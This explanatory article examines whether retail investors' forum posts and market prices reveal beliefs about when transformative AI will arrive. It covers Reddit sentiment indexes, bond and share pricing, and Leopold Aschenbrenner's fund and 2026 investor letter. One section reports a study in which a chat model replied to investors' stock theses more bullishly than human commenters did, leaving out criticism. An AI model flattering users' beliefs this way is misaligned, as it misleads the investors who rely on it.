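# What Retail Investors and Market Prices Say About the Future of AI

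## How investors' beliefs about AI reach prices

Anyone who buys a share or a bond takes a view of the future, and since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 that view has had to include artificial intelligence (AI). Many investors also express their views on internet forums, in surveys, on calls with shareholders and in research reports. Economists and AI forecasters study both these statements and market prices, hoping to learn when AI will change the economy and by how much. People often confuse whether an investor's opinion helps to predict share prices with whether it helps to predict AI, but an investor can be right about prices while knowing almost nothing about AI.

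### Retail investors and where they speak

Retail investors are individuals who invest their own money, as opposed to institutions such as funds and banks. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that they accounted for 10% of US stock trading in 2010, nearly 25% during the pandemic, around 20% by mid-2025 and 17% in the first quarter of 2026. Wagner and Metzler cite these estimates in *When the crowd speaks* as background to a sentiment index they built from Reddit posts.

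Other estimates are much higher. MEMX's *Retail Trading Insights* (2025) put the retail share at 30–37% of daily volume in September 2025, when the Bloomberg series was near 20%. Wholesale firms fill most retail orders off exchanges, so analysts have to infer which trades came from retail investors. The 17% figure is therefore better evidence of a trend than of the exact retail share. US households directly hold nearly 38% of US shares, according to industry figures quoted in Shah's *The American retail investor*, but owners who never trade have little effect on day-to-day prices.

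Phone apps, commission-free trading and the lockdowns of 2020 brought many of the new retail investors into the market. In 2025 retail investors traded $5.4 trillion of shares and exchange-traded funds, nearly 47% more than in 2024, according to figures from the data firm Vanda reported in *How 'dumb money' took over stock markets* (Veiga, 2026).

Retail investors talk mostly on forums. The Reddit community r/wallstreetbets, known for high-risk bets and jokes, had 19.9 million members in April 2026, and the more sober r/investing had 3.3 million. Surveys such as the American Association of Individual Investors' ask people directly whether they are optimistic. Professionals use earnings calls and analyst reports. On an earnings call, a listed company's executives present the quarter's results and take questions. In an analyst report, an employee of a bank or broker forecasts a company's revenue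 and profit and estimates what its shares are worth. These speakers have different reasons to distort the truth, since an anonymous poster loses nothing by being wrong in public and an executive usually owns shares in the company under discussion.

### What there is to forecast

Transformative AI is AI that greatly changes economic growth or living standards, or that threatens human survival, but definitions vary in how large the effect must be. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) define it as technology at least as consequential as the agricultural or industrial revolution. For "aligned" AI, which pursues goals that match human values, they require growth in world output above 30% a year; for unaligned AI, they assume human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, require only "a large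 and sustained impact on living standards", whether through consumption or existential risk. US economic growth of 5% a year would arguably meet this second definition but fall far short of 30%, even though Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, calls 5% "astounding" in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Readers therefore need to know which definition a study uses before they can interpret its finding about whether investors expect transformative AI.

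An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. In an influential 2020 forecast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs, projected the growth of computing power, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Two years later she moved it to 2040. Machine learning researchers surveyed in the same period gave medians around 2060 for AI that outperforms people at every task. All of these forecasts predate ChatGPT.

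The people who forecast when transformative AI will arrive are not typical savers. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economic model of how households would prepare for transformative AI, takes its dates from Cotra and from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The paper acknowledges that the average household probably believes something quite different, and that many households, which also own shares and bonds, simply expect current conditions to continue.

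### From a belief to a price

A share entitles its owner to part of the company's future profits. Its price is what investors will pay today for those profits, and a dollar due later is worth less than a dollar now. If investors demand a return of 10% a year, a dollar due in one year is worth 91 cents today, and a dollar due in seven years is worth 51 cents. This adjustment is called discounting, and the 10% is the discount rate. The price is the sum of the payments *D* expected in each year *t*, each divided by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is the discount rate. When the payment is the same every year forever and starts a year from now, the sum simplifies to *P* = *D*/*r*.

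At a 10% discount rate, a share in a company that will pay $10 a share every year forever costs $10/0.10, or $100. Suppose another company's AI products will earn twice as much, $20 a share every year forever, but nothing until they are ready. If the first payment were a year away, the share would cost $200. Each further year of delay divides that price by 1.1, so a further delay of about 7.3 years (the solution of 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> = 2) cancels out the doubled profits and brings the price back to $100.

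The same $100 fits many other beliefs about the company:

| Yearly payment per share | First payment | Chance that it ever comes | Discount rate | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | in 1 year | certain | 10% | $100 |
| $20 | in about 8 years | certain | 10% | $100 |
| $100 | in about 25 years | certain | 10% | $100 |
| $20 | in 1 year | 50% | 10% | $100 |
| $20 | in 1 year | certain | 20% | $100 |

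To get a date from the last column, an analyst has to assume the size of the profits, their probability and the discount rate, and then solve for the timing. The result is a market-implied belief, which is an expectation inferred from a price using a model. Investors may never have stated this belief, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions used to infer it.

The bottom row matters because, as Andrews and Farboodi point out, a share price can move when investors expect different payments or when they discount the same payments differently, and the price alone does not show which happened. AI could change both expected payments and the discount rate at once. In an appendix to a January 2023 forum essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up interest rates, and the discount rate with them, possibly by enough to lower share prices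 even as expected profits rose.

They also give other reasons to distrust share prices as a guide to timelines. Shares would be worthless after human extinction, so a chipmaker's high share price cannot be a sign that investors fear extinction. A government might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI. And a stock index covers only listed companies, so investors could be sure that a private laboratory was a year from success without the index showing it. That last gap narrowed in November 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for retail investors. The shares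 closed their first day 17% above the offer price. Buyers at that price, like the buyers in the table, were still paying for some mixture of size, date and probability.

### Why a price might be well informed

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect the available information, because greed drives investors to act on what they know. If you knew that General Motors would earn far more next year than its share price reflected, you would buy the shares. Others with the same knowledge would buy too, raising the price until the shares were no longer a bargain. So an ordinary investor should not expect to beat the market with news that everybody has. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish write in their essay that the current price is "almost certainly wrong" but is still the best available guess, in that no one can say whether it is too high or too low.

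In two cases, traders seem to have worked out a hidden fact. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, share price movements suggest that traders identified the responsible contractor before any official finding. In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares of lithium producers had jumped after hydrogen bomb tests were announced, while shares of companies producing radioactive metals had stayed flat. He correctly inferred that the bomb used lithium. But these are selected examples, and in both, the fact already existed and some people knew it, whereas nobody knows the date of transformative AI.

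Prices depend on beliefs about the distant future. Halperin estimates that the average payment behind the US stock market is 10 to 20 years away. He cites an essay that the research firm Citrini published in February 2026 as evidence of how far ahead investors look. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when AI has replaced office workers and consumer spending has collapsed. The essay spread widely, and share prices allegedly fell in response. If they did, investors were thinking years ahead. But under the efficient market hypothesis, prices should move only on new information, and the essay vividly described possibilities that anybody could already have considered.

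The efficient-market hypothesis is hard to test, for a reason the economist Eugene Fama gave in 1970. Showing that a price is wrong requires a model of the right price, and if the price and the model disagree, the model may be wrong instead. Every attempt to infer AI timelines from a price has the same problem.

### Why a price might miss something

Correcting a price takes investors willing to buy and sell, and there may be too few of them for an idea as strange as transformative AI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), Halperin recalled that two or three years earlier very few people in finance had given it any thought. By the time of the interview, one fund had built its strategy on the idea. This was Situational Awareness, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which reportedly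 held about $1.5 billion. The 2023 essay put privately held US government bonds alone at roughly $17 trillion, more than ten thousand times as much. The Citrini episode suggests that the subject had reached far more investors by early 2026, though they did not necessarily trade on it.

A bet can also fail even when the belief behind it is right. Prices may move the wrong way first, and an investor who borrowed to make the bet may have to close it at a loss before prices correct. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a bet on AI also pays only if other investors change their minds while money still matters. The investor would have no chance to collect if an unaligned AI killed everyone overnight, and the winnings would matter little if AI made everyone extremely rich.

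Mispricing can also persist because a bet takes a long time to pay. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Halperin gave the example of election betting. Four years before a US presidential election, the odds often give a real chance to people who will plainly never be president. Suppose the market puts such a candidate at 5%. A trader can pay 95 cents for a contract that returns a dollar if the candidate loses. The profit is nearly certain, but it comes to about 1.3% a year, so a sensible trader puts the money in something better and the odds stay wrong. Halperin said that theory and data both suggest such errors are worse the longer the bet takes to pay, and a bet on the AI of the 2040s takes much longer than four years.

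### Who posts and who sets the price

Chow and colleagues describe a price as, crudely, an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. A fund with $1 billion then counts for as much as 100,000 people with $10,000 each. On a forum, those people would count for far more than the fund, because its manager has at most one account and probably does not post. Wagner and Metzler also describe forum posters as more speculative than typical retail investors.

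In the five trading days to November 12, 2026, for example, retail investors bought $1.86 billion more of the AI chipmaker Nvidia than they sold, according to EconoTimes' *Retail Investors Net Bought $1.86 Billion in Nvidia Over Five Sessions* (2026). This was among their heaviest buying of the stock on record, but the price fell 8.6%. Retail buyers may have slowed the fall, but larger sellers pushed the price down, and anyone predicting it from cheerful forum posts that week would have been wrong.

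Human investors seldom act forcefully on their stated expectations, according to 2021 research by Giglio and colleagues cited in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026). Possible reasons are trading costs, procrastination, lack of confidence and inattention. People also trade without changing their views about AI. *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* (Kawa, 2026) reports that customers of the trading app Robinhood did their heaviest net selling of individual shares in 2026 on Friday, November 20, a day after one of their biggest days of net buying. Few of them can have revised their AI timelines overnight, and the market's fall of well over 5% in five sessions is enough to explain the selling.

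### Three tests of a usable signal

The simplest test of a source is whether it predicts prices. Researchers have plenty of data for this and can, for instance, compare today's mood on a forum with tomorrow's share prices. But a link that lasts a day, though of some use to a trader, doesn't help someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do in 2035.

Testing whether a source predicts AI progress is a separate and harder task. It requires a dated statement about an outcome that somebody can measure, such as a company's AI revenue, its spending on data centers or the capabilities of its next model. "AI is the future" can't be tested, because no outcome would prove it false. Growth of 30% a year has not arrived, so nobody can yet score forecasts of when it will, and sources have to be judged on their record with nearer milestones. A rising share price doesn't show that buyers predicted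 AI progress either. Nvidia's shares rose roughly tenfold between early 2023 and September 2025, and everyone who held them throughout that period earned the same percentage return, whether they had thought hard about AI or followed a tip.

The third test is whether a source adds anything to what AI experts and forecasting sites have already said. A source can be less accurate than the experts and still pass. If experts put a milestone four years too early and investors put it six years too late, the average of the two is only one year late. But this works only if the two groups' errors are separate, which is hard to establish when forum users read expert forecasts and experts watch Nvidia's share price. The research has the same problem. Andrews and Farboodi use movements in a Metaculus forecast to decide which AI model releases were good news about AI progress, so their bond market results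 partly reflect that forecast.

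## What investors write about AI on forums

Forums hold the largest public record of what retail investors think about AI. Four of the busiest are communities on Reddit: r/wallstreetbets, r/investing, r/stocks and r/options. Their member counts are a poor measure of how many people write about AI, because they include people who joined years ago and never post. On StockTwits, users attach short messages to a company's ticker symbol (NVDA for Nvidia), and the site turns the messages about each company into a score from "extremely bearish" (expecting the price to fall) to "extremely bullish" (expecting it to rise). Longer arguments tend to appear on older message boards, such as those on the investment site Motley Fool.

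### A count of 113,148 posts

In 2026 MarketWise, which sells investment research, analyzed 113,148 Reddit posts and comments about nine companies: Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Palantir, AMD, Oracle and C3.ai. It drew them from r/StockMarket and the four communities above. According to The Cryptonomist's *Reddit AI stock sentiment splits as Amazon beats Nvidia on favorability*, 61% of the discussion was positive. Amazon had the highest positive share, 71.6%, and Oracle the highest negative share, 28.8%. Nvidia drew the most mentions, 25,368.

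Monthly posts grew nearly 21-fold between January 2022 and February 2026. The growth looks steeper because the count starts almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few investors thought of these companies as AI stocks. Discussion peaked in November 2025 at 10,432 posts and comments, more than four times the monthly average. Malik (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Retail Traders Are Getting Bearish Days Ahead Of Q4 Print*, recalls that worries about AI spending and high share prices set off a sharp market fall that month. People also post more when they are frightened, so the peak may reflect fear as well as enthusiasm.

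To score the posts, MarketWise used VADER, a program built around a list of several thousand words, each with a positive or negative rating. VADER combines the ratings of the words it finds in a post into a total, adjusting for things like negations and exclamation marks. It can't detect sarcasm, so someone who writes "Great, another $50 billion for data centers" in despair would probably count as an optimist. Irony can also be scored correctly by accident. Money Digest's *'What Could Go Wrong?' Reddit Reacts To Historic 'AI Bubble'* quotes a Reddit user who responded to a claim about the size of the AI bubble with "Meh, what could go wrong?" The joke was pessimistic, and a word list would probably mark it as negative because it contains "wrong".

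Programs that measure sentiment can also misread boasts. Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion on May 30, 2023, according to T0@st's *NVIDIA's Value Now Exceeds $1 Trillion*. An r/wallstreetbets user celebrated the milestone by telling AI bears to "prepare to get AI'ed", in a post reproduced in Slope of Hope's *Jensen’s Message to You*. A human reader can tell that the writer is delighted, but the post contains almost no ordinary praise for a program to detect.

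Even if every post were scored correctly, it would be unclear what the 61% measures. A happy post about Amazon may be about its delivery business or a lucky trade, and someone certain that AI will transform the economy can still write an angry post about Oracle's share price. People also like to talk about stocks they own, so the positive percentage might be above half for any group of popular companies. Without the same score for banks or oil producers, nobody can tell whether 61% is high. MarketWise also has a commercial interest, since people excited about AI stocks are potential customers for its research.

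On February 19, 2026, StockTwits' sentiment score for Nvidia was "bearish", but Malik, who writes for the site, found users' comments broadly upbeat. The score had risen from "extremely bearish" two days earlier, and the number of messages about the company had fallen 42% in a month. One user blamed the weak share price on thin trading and expected it to recover by the following week. The low score may reflect a dull month for the shares and a threatened war with Iran, both in the news at the time, rather than a change in users' views of AI.

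### What the posters argue

Reading threads, unlike counting them, shows why people are hopeful or afraid about AI. But a handful of threads selected from a great many shows only what kinds of argument investors make, not how common each kind is.

In early 2023, when Nvidia was worth about $500 billion, a user called bowtrix complained on the charting site TradingView that its shares cost 131 times yearly earnings per share. In the thread, *Lights out for the AI narrative*, bowtrix predicted that almost all AI investments would fail, as in the dot-com bubble, and that the one big winner might not exist yet. Nvidia's value doubled within months. The post was badly wrong as advice about Nvidia's shares, but its broader prediction about AI investments has no deadline and could still come true.

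The comparison returned in December 2025, when the columnist Mackintosh (2025) pointed out in *The eerie parallels between AI mania and the dot-com bubble* that Cisco, the world's most valuable company in March 2000, had only just regained its share price from that time. Users shared the column on the Motley Fool's boards, in *The Eerie Parallels*, and on a forum for retirement savers, where TommyIV summarized it in *AI Mania and the Dot-Com Bubble*.

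In another Motley Fool thread from about that time, *Is it a bubble?*, a poster replied that railroads and the internet carried on after their investors lost money, and that people now use the optical fiber laid during the boom. On this view, a crash in AI shares would not show that AI had failed. The same poster joked that "Armageddon still could be a couple years away", and posters in these threads rarely give a more precise date. Jurrien Timmer of the fund company Fidelity was more specific, expecting US shares to peak in October 2026 and then decline, according to Stocktwits' *Fidelity’s Jurrien Timmer Says It’s Still ‘Early Days’ For AI Bubble Talks*. Stocktwits users were "extremely bullish" on Nvidia at the time.

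In a gold rush, the people who sell picks and shovels earn money whether or not the miners find gold. A Motley Fool poster applied this idea to investing in AI around mid-2023 in *AI ecosystem components relevant to our investing style*, listing Nvidia and Google as suppliers of computing power. The poster also argued that customers who have built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework, have a reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips because CUDA runs only on them.

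This argument appeals to investors because it requires little knowledge of AI. They don't have to guess which AI company will win, or when AI will be able to do a particular job, as long as somebody keeps ordering chips. The argument's weak point is competition. Around mid-2024, someone who worked with both semiconductors and AI, and owned no Nvidia shares, opened the Motley Fool thread *Nvidia* by warning that hardware eventually becomes a commodity and that AMD and Intel already sold comparable products. Nvidia's tenfold rise up to September 2025 favored investors who bought despite this risk.

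In *Bear's Portfolio through 12/2023*, another poster reported selling out of Nvidia that December, before much of the rise. Published trades are easier to score than opinions but hard to read as forecasts. This poster held only a few stocks at a time, had seen the portfolio fall more than 60% between 2021 and 2022, and may have sold for reasons unrelated to AI's prospects.

**Whether the spending can pay back.** Around autumn 2025, a poster in the Motley Fool thread *The Real "AI Risk"* argued that the real danger was an AI boom that never delivered. The poster recalled that companies had planned to pour money into the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds, but then didn't. Another example in the thread is kitchen appliances that can connect to the internet. The feature works, but many buyers never switch it on because it does too little for them. Early investors can still get rich from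 such a technology if they sell their shares in time.

A few months later, StockTwits users cited the same data-center spending as the best reason to own Nvidia. The two groups' views are compatible, because money spent on chips is revenue for Nvidia this year whether or not the buyers ever earn it back. If they don't, Nvidia's orders will fall later.

**Trust in executives.** One poster in the *Nvidia* thread answered the warning about hardware largely by pointing to the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The poster wrote that Huang was "light years ahead" of every other chief executive and had seen the AI boom coming ten years before. The poster added that it was only "Year 1.5" of the AI revolution and that the problems people worried about were still far away. Huang's early bet on AI is some evidence of foresight, but investors remember the executives whose visions came true, and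 executives who planned for the metaverse presumably sounded confident too.

**Experience with AI tools.** In *Investment general discussion thread*, on the Straight Dope message board, a self-described AI skeptic asked an AI how often fast market rises end in crashes. It answered that prices had risen more than 60% within 12 to 18 months about seven times in 120 years, and that a crash had followed every time. The poster repeated the figures without the seven dates or a definition of a crash, so readers can't check them. Still, the exchange shows that a person can find AI useful for research while doubting the industry built around it. Using a tool teaches people much more about what AI can do today than about what it will do in five years or whether the company behind it will make a profit.

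**Job loss.** The Citrini essay of February 2026, a scenario in which AI replaces office workers by June 2028, also reached HumbleDollar, a personal finance site. The poster who started the thread *Is AI going to affect our investments* found it "very scary reading" but worried more about the US national debt, then $38 trillion. A sentiment-scoring program would probably classify the post as pessimistic, but the poster was considering whether AI might become powerful enough to upend the economy in little more than two years. Few of the optimistic posts about Nvidia consider that possibility.

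The arguments differ more in their timing than in their tone:

| Argument | When the gain or loss is due | Date or probability named |
|---|---|---|
| AI resembles the dot-com boom | A crash comes before profits justify the prices | "A couple years" in one post |
| Buy the suppliers | Suppliers earn now, whoever wins later | None |
| The spending may not pay back | Companies stop spending before the payoff comes | None |
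| Executives know what they are doing | Trouble is still far away | None |
| Experience with AI tools | No particular time | Seven crashes after seven fast rises |
| AI will take jobs | By mid-2028 | June 2028, borrowed from the Citrini essay |

These posts are mostly about whether a stock is overpriced. None gives a probability that AI will reach some capability by some year, so they can't be scored as AI timeline forecasts.

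### Investors who start from a date

LessWrong users have long been interested in AI risk, and Effective Altruism Forum users try to work out how to do the most good. On both forums, people often start with a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive and then ask what they should buy. The January 2023 essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish appeared on both. If its argument is right, someone who expects transformative AI sooner than market prices imply can profit by betting that interest rates will rise.

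Some readers tried to place the bet and found it awkward. One considered betting against a fund that holds long-dated, inflation-protected US government bonds, which meant borrowing shares in the fund and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The borrowing fee ran from 4% to more than 6% a year, enough to consume much of the expected profit. The same reader then spent nearly two months trying to sell a futures contract tied to short-term interest rates in December 2032, and concluded that hardly anybody was paying attention to it. They settled for a bet that rates would rise between 2025 and 2029, because contracts for those years had enough buyers and sellers. Economists who infer beliefs from prices assume that somebody is trading on the distant future, but almost nobody was doing so in this part of the market.

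Another reader returned to the discussion when interest rates were at a 16-year high and noted that a fund betting against long-term government bonds had gained more than 60%. Central banks had been raising rates to fight inflation, so the bet could make money even if everyone's AI timeline was wrong. The reader who had struggled with the futures contracts had suspected from the start that chip shares were a better bet on AI than bonds.

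### Situational Awareness

The best-known investor to trade on short timelines is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose fund is named after a series of essays he published in June 2024, after OpenAI fired him. In the essays, he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, "strikingly plausible" by 2027, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts. He also predicted that AI would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026, in a passage that The Free Press quotes.

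On the day the essays came out, Aschenbrenner explained in an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast how these dates connect to an investment. He said AI "is an industrial process" in which each new model needs a larger cluster of computers, then new power plants and eventually new chip factories. This repeats the picks-and-shovels argument but adds a timetable that investors can use to decide how much to buy and how soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought the essays made a case that the world had not come close to "pricing in" what was about to happen, according to Fortune (2025). An AI governance expert told the magazine that the ideas were already common wisdom among insiders.

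The fund invested in line with the argument. Fortune (2026) reported that by early 2026 its largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells for generating electricity, and that it had also added to or opened positions in the computing company CoreWeave and the cryptocurrency miner Cipher Mining. According to The Free Press, the fund also bet against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit because it expected AI to destroy their business. The public filings cover purchases of US-listed shares but omit bets on falling prices and holdings abroad, so outsiders could see only some of the fund's positions.

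Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, collects the fund's returns up to the middle of 2026, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the quarter that followed. Together they imply this path for an investor who put in $100 at the start of April 2025:

| Period | Return | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | +67% | $167 |
| July–September 2025 | +33% | $222 |
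| October–December 2025 | +56% | $346 |
| January–June 2026 | +439% | $1,868 |
| July–September 2026 | −65% | $654 |

The early investor still had more than six times the original stake, but anyone who invested at the end of June 2026 had lost about two-thirds of their money by the end of September.

The loss came from borrowing. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites reports that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own holds four dollars of shares, so it loses 40% of its own money if the shares fall 10%, and all of it if they fall 25%. In July 2026 investors grew impatient with AI spending that had brought no clear returns, much as the Motley Fool poster had feared, and memory-chip shares such as SK Hynix and SanDisk dropped by 30%. Rival traders worked out what the fund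 owned and bet against those shares. The fund's banks demanded more collateral, so it sold shares to raise the money, which pushed prices down further.

The bets against other companies did not make up for the losses, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026). Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of the listed portfolio at more than 10% below market value. Situational Awareness had grown to $45 billion and ended the month with $10 billion, including its stake in Anthropic. Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (2026) reported that the fund made a new $400 million bet within days.

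Neither the gains nor the crash shows whether Aschenbrenner is right about AI. An investor who expected companies to spend heavily on data centers until 2027 and then find that AI had stopped improving would have bought many of the same shares and made the same profits. The July loss gives little reason to change a forecast of superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's written predictions are better evidence. The journalist Stephen Witt, in a *New Yorker* passage that Varun quotes, lists several from 2024 that have come true: AI infrastructure spending on the scale of the US defense budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. Few forum posters have a similar record. But Aschenbrenner developed his expertise at an AI lab and is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive, so his success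 mostly supports what AI insiders already believed and doesn't show that investors know something insiders don't.

### The November 2026 letter

Aschenbrenner's latest forecasts are in a letter to his investors dated November 24, 2026. He expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and expects most of today's companies to lose their value before then, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028*. His fund has stopped borrowing and, for now, stopped betting on falling prices, though he may do both again.

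According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), Aschenbrenner predicts in the 167-page letter that Claude will automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November. He expects an automated researcher better than any human by the end of 2027. He reasons that the effective computing power behind AI has grown about tenfold a year, with better hardware and better algorithms each contributing roughly threefold, and that AI is now speeding up the work on algorithms. He concedes that he assumed the curve behind the Claude dates rather than fitting it to data.

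Reports of the letter disagree about one of these forecasts. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家*, relays a summary that forecasts a 50% chance of full automation in June 2027, rather than the automation of half the work. 黃 also cautions that nobody has confirmed that the copy circulating online is the one the fund sent. Scoring the forecast in June 2027 will require the original wording.

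The revenue forecasts are easier to check. Aschenbrenner expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and 黃 reports a figure of more than $640 billion for Anthropic alone. Professional investors generally expect $120 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic, according to 凤凰网. In October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. It had grown 47% in the third quarter, more slowly than in the second. If it kept growing at 47% a quarter, the annual rate would reach roughly $490 billion by the end of 2027, far above what most professionals expect but well short of Aschenbrenner's combined forecast, which would require faster growth.

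Elon Musk replied to the letter on X on November 29. He agreed that superintelligence and robots would far surpass everything humans do, but said that timing matters enormously for an investor on such a volatile curve. Aschenbrenner told his investors that either the fund or the market will turn out within a year to have been badly wrong, which leaves him little room to be wrong about timing.

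## How opinions spread on forums and whether they predict anything

Aschenbrenner set out his reasoning at length, but most forum users get at least some of their opinions from one another. Ten thousand people who had each thought about AI separately would together know far more than ten thousand who had read the same popular post.

### How one user persuades another

Persuasion is hard to prove, because two people who turn optimistic about Nvidia in the same week may have read the same news. Semenova and Winkler (2021), in *Social contagion and asset prices*, tried to get around this using r/wallstreetbets posts from 2012 to July 2020. They found 8,173 users who had posted at least twice about the same stock, and looked at other people's posts about it between the two. They predicted the mood of those people from what they had written earlier, because fresh news could have shaped their mood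 at the time, and then checked whether the user's second post had moved toward the predicted mood.

When the odds that other posters were bullish rather than bearish doubled, the odds that a user's next post was bullish rose by 14%. A second method, which traced whose posts each user had commented on, gave a larger effect, and the two estimates averaged 19%. For someone equally likely to write a bullish or a bearish post, a 19% increase in the odds raises the chance of a bullish one from 50% to about 54%. A rising share price also made users more bullish. Interest in a stock grew faster and faster, then peaked and faded, much as an epidemic does.

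Even a nudge of four percentage points can matter, because shared opinions quickly reduce what a crowd knows. If any two posters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* opinions is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation among the 10,432 posts and comments that MarketWise counted in November 2025, but if it were 0.1, their average would be only as accurate as that of about ten independent opinions.

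Reddit users mostly see whatever is popular when they log in, while StockTwits users choose whom to follow. *Echo Chambers* (Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins, 2021) studied those choices among 400,000 StockTwits users between 2013 and 2020. Bulls were five times as likely as bears to follow someone bullish about the same stock. Over 50 days, a bull therefore saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did. Self-described professionals also tended to follow people who agreed with them, and the tendency was two to three times as strong among users who said they had just traded the stock as among those who only gave an opinion.

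The effect nearly doubled around earnings announcements. Even with hard figures available, bulls and bears each looked for more people who agreed with them. If Nvidia's investors behave the same way, its quarterly results may do little to settle arguments about AI.

About 80% of the messages that StockTwits users labeled bullish or bearish in those years were bullish. MarketWise's finding that 61% of Reddit discussion of AI companies was positive looks unremarkable next to that, although the two figures come from different sites and methods.

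### Replies from an AI

Some investors now try out their ideas on a chatbot. Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, compared a chatbot's replies with people's replies to r/wallstreetbets "due diligence" posts, in which a user makes a detailed case about a stock. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, reply to posts that people had also answered. To measure each reply's effect, they recorded the probability a model assigned to the stock rising when given the original post alone and then with the reply attached.

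The average human reply lowered that probability by 23 percentage points, and the average AI reply raised it by 3. The AI was also more bullish than the humans when the original post was bearish, so it wasn't just agreeing with the poster. Telling it to answer as a professional investor closed only 14% of the gap.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The model that wrote the replies also judged them, and when the researchers used a version without chat training as the judge, the gap fell from 26 points to about 11. Commenters on r/wallstreetbets may also be harsher than most people. Mistral-7B is far weaker than the assistants people use in late 2026, which may behave differently. But if they show a similar gap, an investor who asks a chatbot about an AI stock will miss much of the criticism that forum commenters would have given.

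### What posters leave out

A forum also records only what people choose to post. Someone who has lost faith in AI stocks may stop writing about them, which leaves the remaining discussion more optimistic than the members as a whole.

In *Talking to Digital Twins*, Bowles, Duch and Sorescu (2026) tried to estimate what "finfluencers", people who discuss investments on social media for an audience, would say about stocks they had not mentioned. They used each person's X account to build a "digital twin", a language model instructed to answer as that person would. Every day they asked each twin whether to buy, hold or sell each of a fixed list of large companies. When the real person had recommended the same stock on the same day, the twin agreed 91.5% of the time. But 84.8% of the observations concerned stocks that the real people had not mentioned.

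The twins' answers predicted returns best for those stocks. When the share of "buy" answers minus the share of "sell" answers was ten percentage points higher, the stock's return relative to its benchmark was 0.24 percentage points higher over the next five trading days and 0.50 points higher over the next ten.

Bowles and colleagues caution that a twin represents a public persona and can't show what the person privately believes or owns. It's also hard to tell how much of the forecasting comes from the finfluencer, since a language model has a good deal of information about large companies and might pick stocks quite well with any persona. The high agreement rate doesn't settle this, because the twin's data may have included the post it agreed with.

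### Turning eight million posts into a number

Wagner and Metzler, two economists at the European Central Bank, have made the most detailed attempt to measure the mood of Reddit's investors. To build their index, they started with 8.49 million posts written in 14 communities between January 2015 and April 2026.

**Labeling.** OpenAI's GPT-5.1 labeled each post by sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) and topic, with a confidence score for each label. Wagner and Metzler dropped posts that weren't about investing and those with either score below 0.7, leaving 4.16 million. They had first tried FinBERT, a model trained on financial text, but it marked too many jokes and ironic posts as neutral. To check the labels, they had GPT-5.1 label 73,669 posts ten more times. The repeats matched the original sentiment 89% of the time and swapped positive for negative in 0.5% of cases. The labels are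 therefore consistent, but this check can't detect jokes that the model misread the same way every time.

**Weighting.** Posts that drew more attention count for more. Each post's weight is

ln(1 + score) + ln(1 + comments),

where the score is upvotes minus downvotes. A post with a score of 10 and 3 comments gets a weight of 3.8, while one with a score of 1,000 and 300 comments gets 12.6. The second post drew about a hundred times the attention but counts only 3.3 times as much, because the logarithms stop a few viral posts from swamping the rest.

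Wagner and Metzler standardize positive and negative posts separately. For each group, they add up the weights of the day's posts, subtract the average daily total over the past 365 days, and divide by the standard deviation of the daily totals over the same period. The index is the positive result minus the negative one. If positive posting is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and negative posting is 0.5 above, the index is 1.

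An index of zero therefore means an ordinary day by the standards of the past year, whether investors are hopeful or gloomy overall. This suits the study of daily share prices, but it would hide the gradual shifts in opinion that matter most for AI timelines. If Reddit's users slowly became convinced over five years that AI would transform the economy, the baseline would shift with their views and the index would drift back toward zero.

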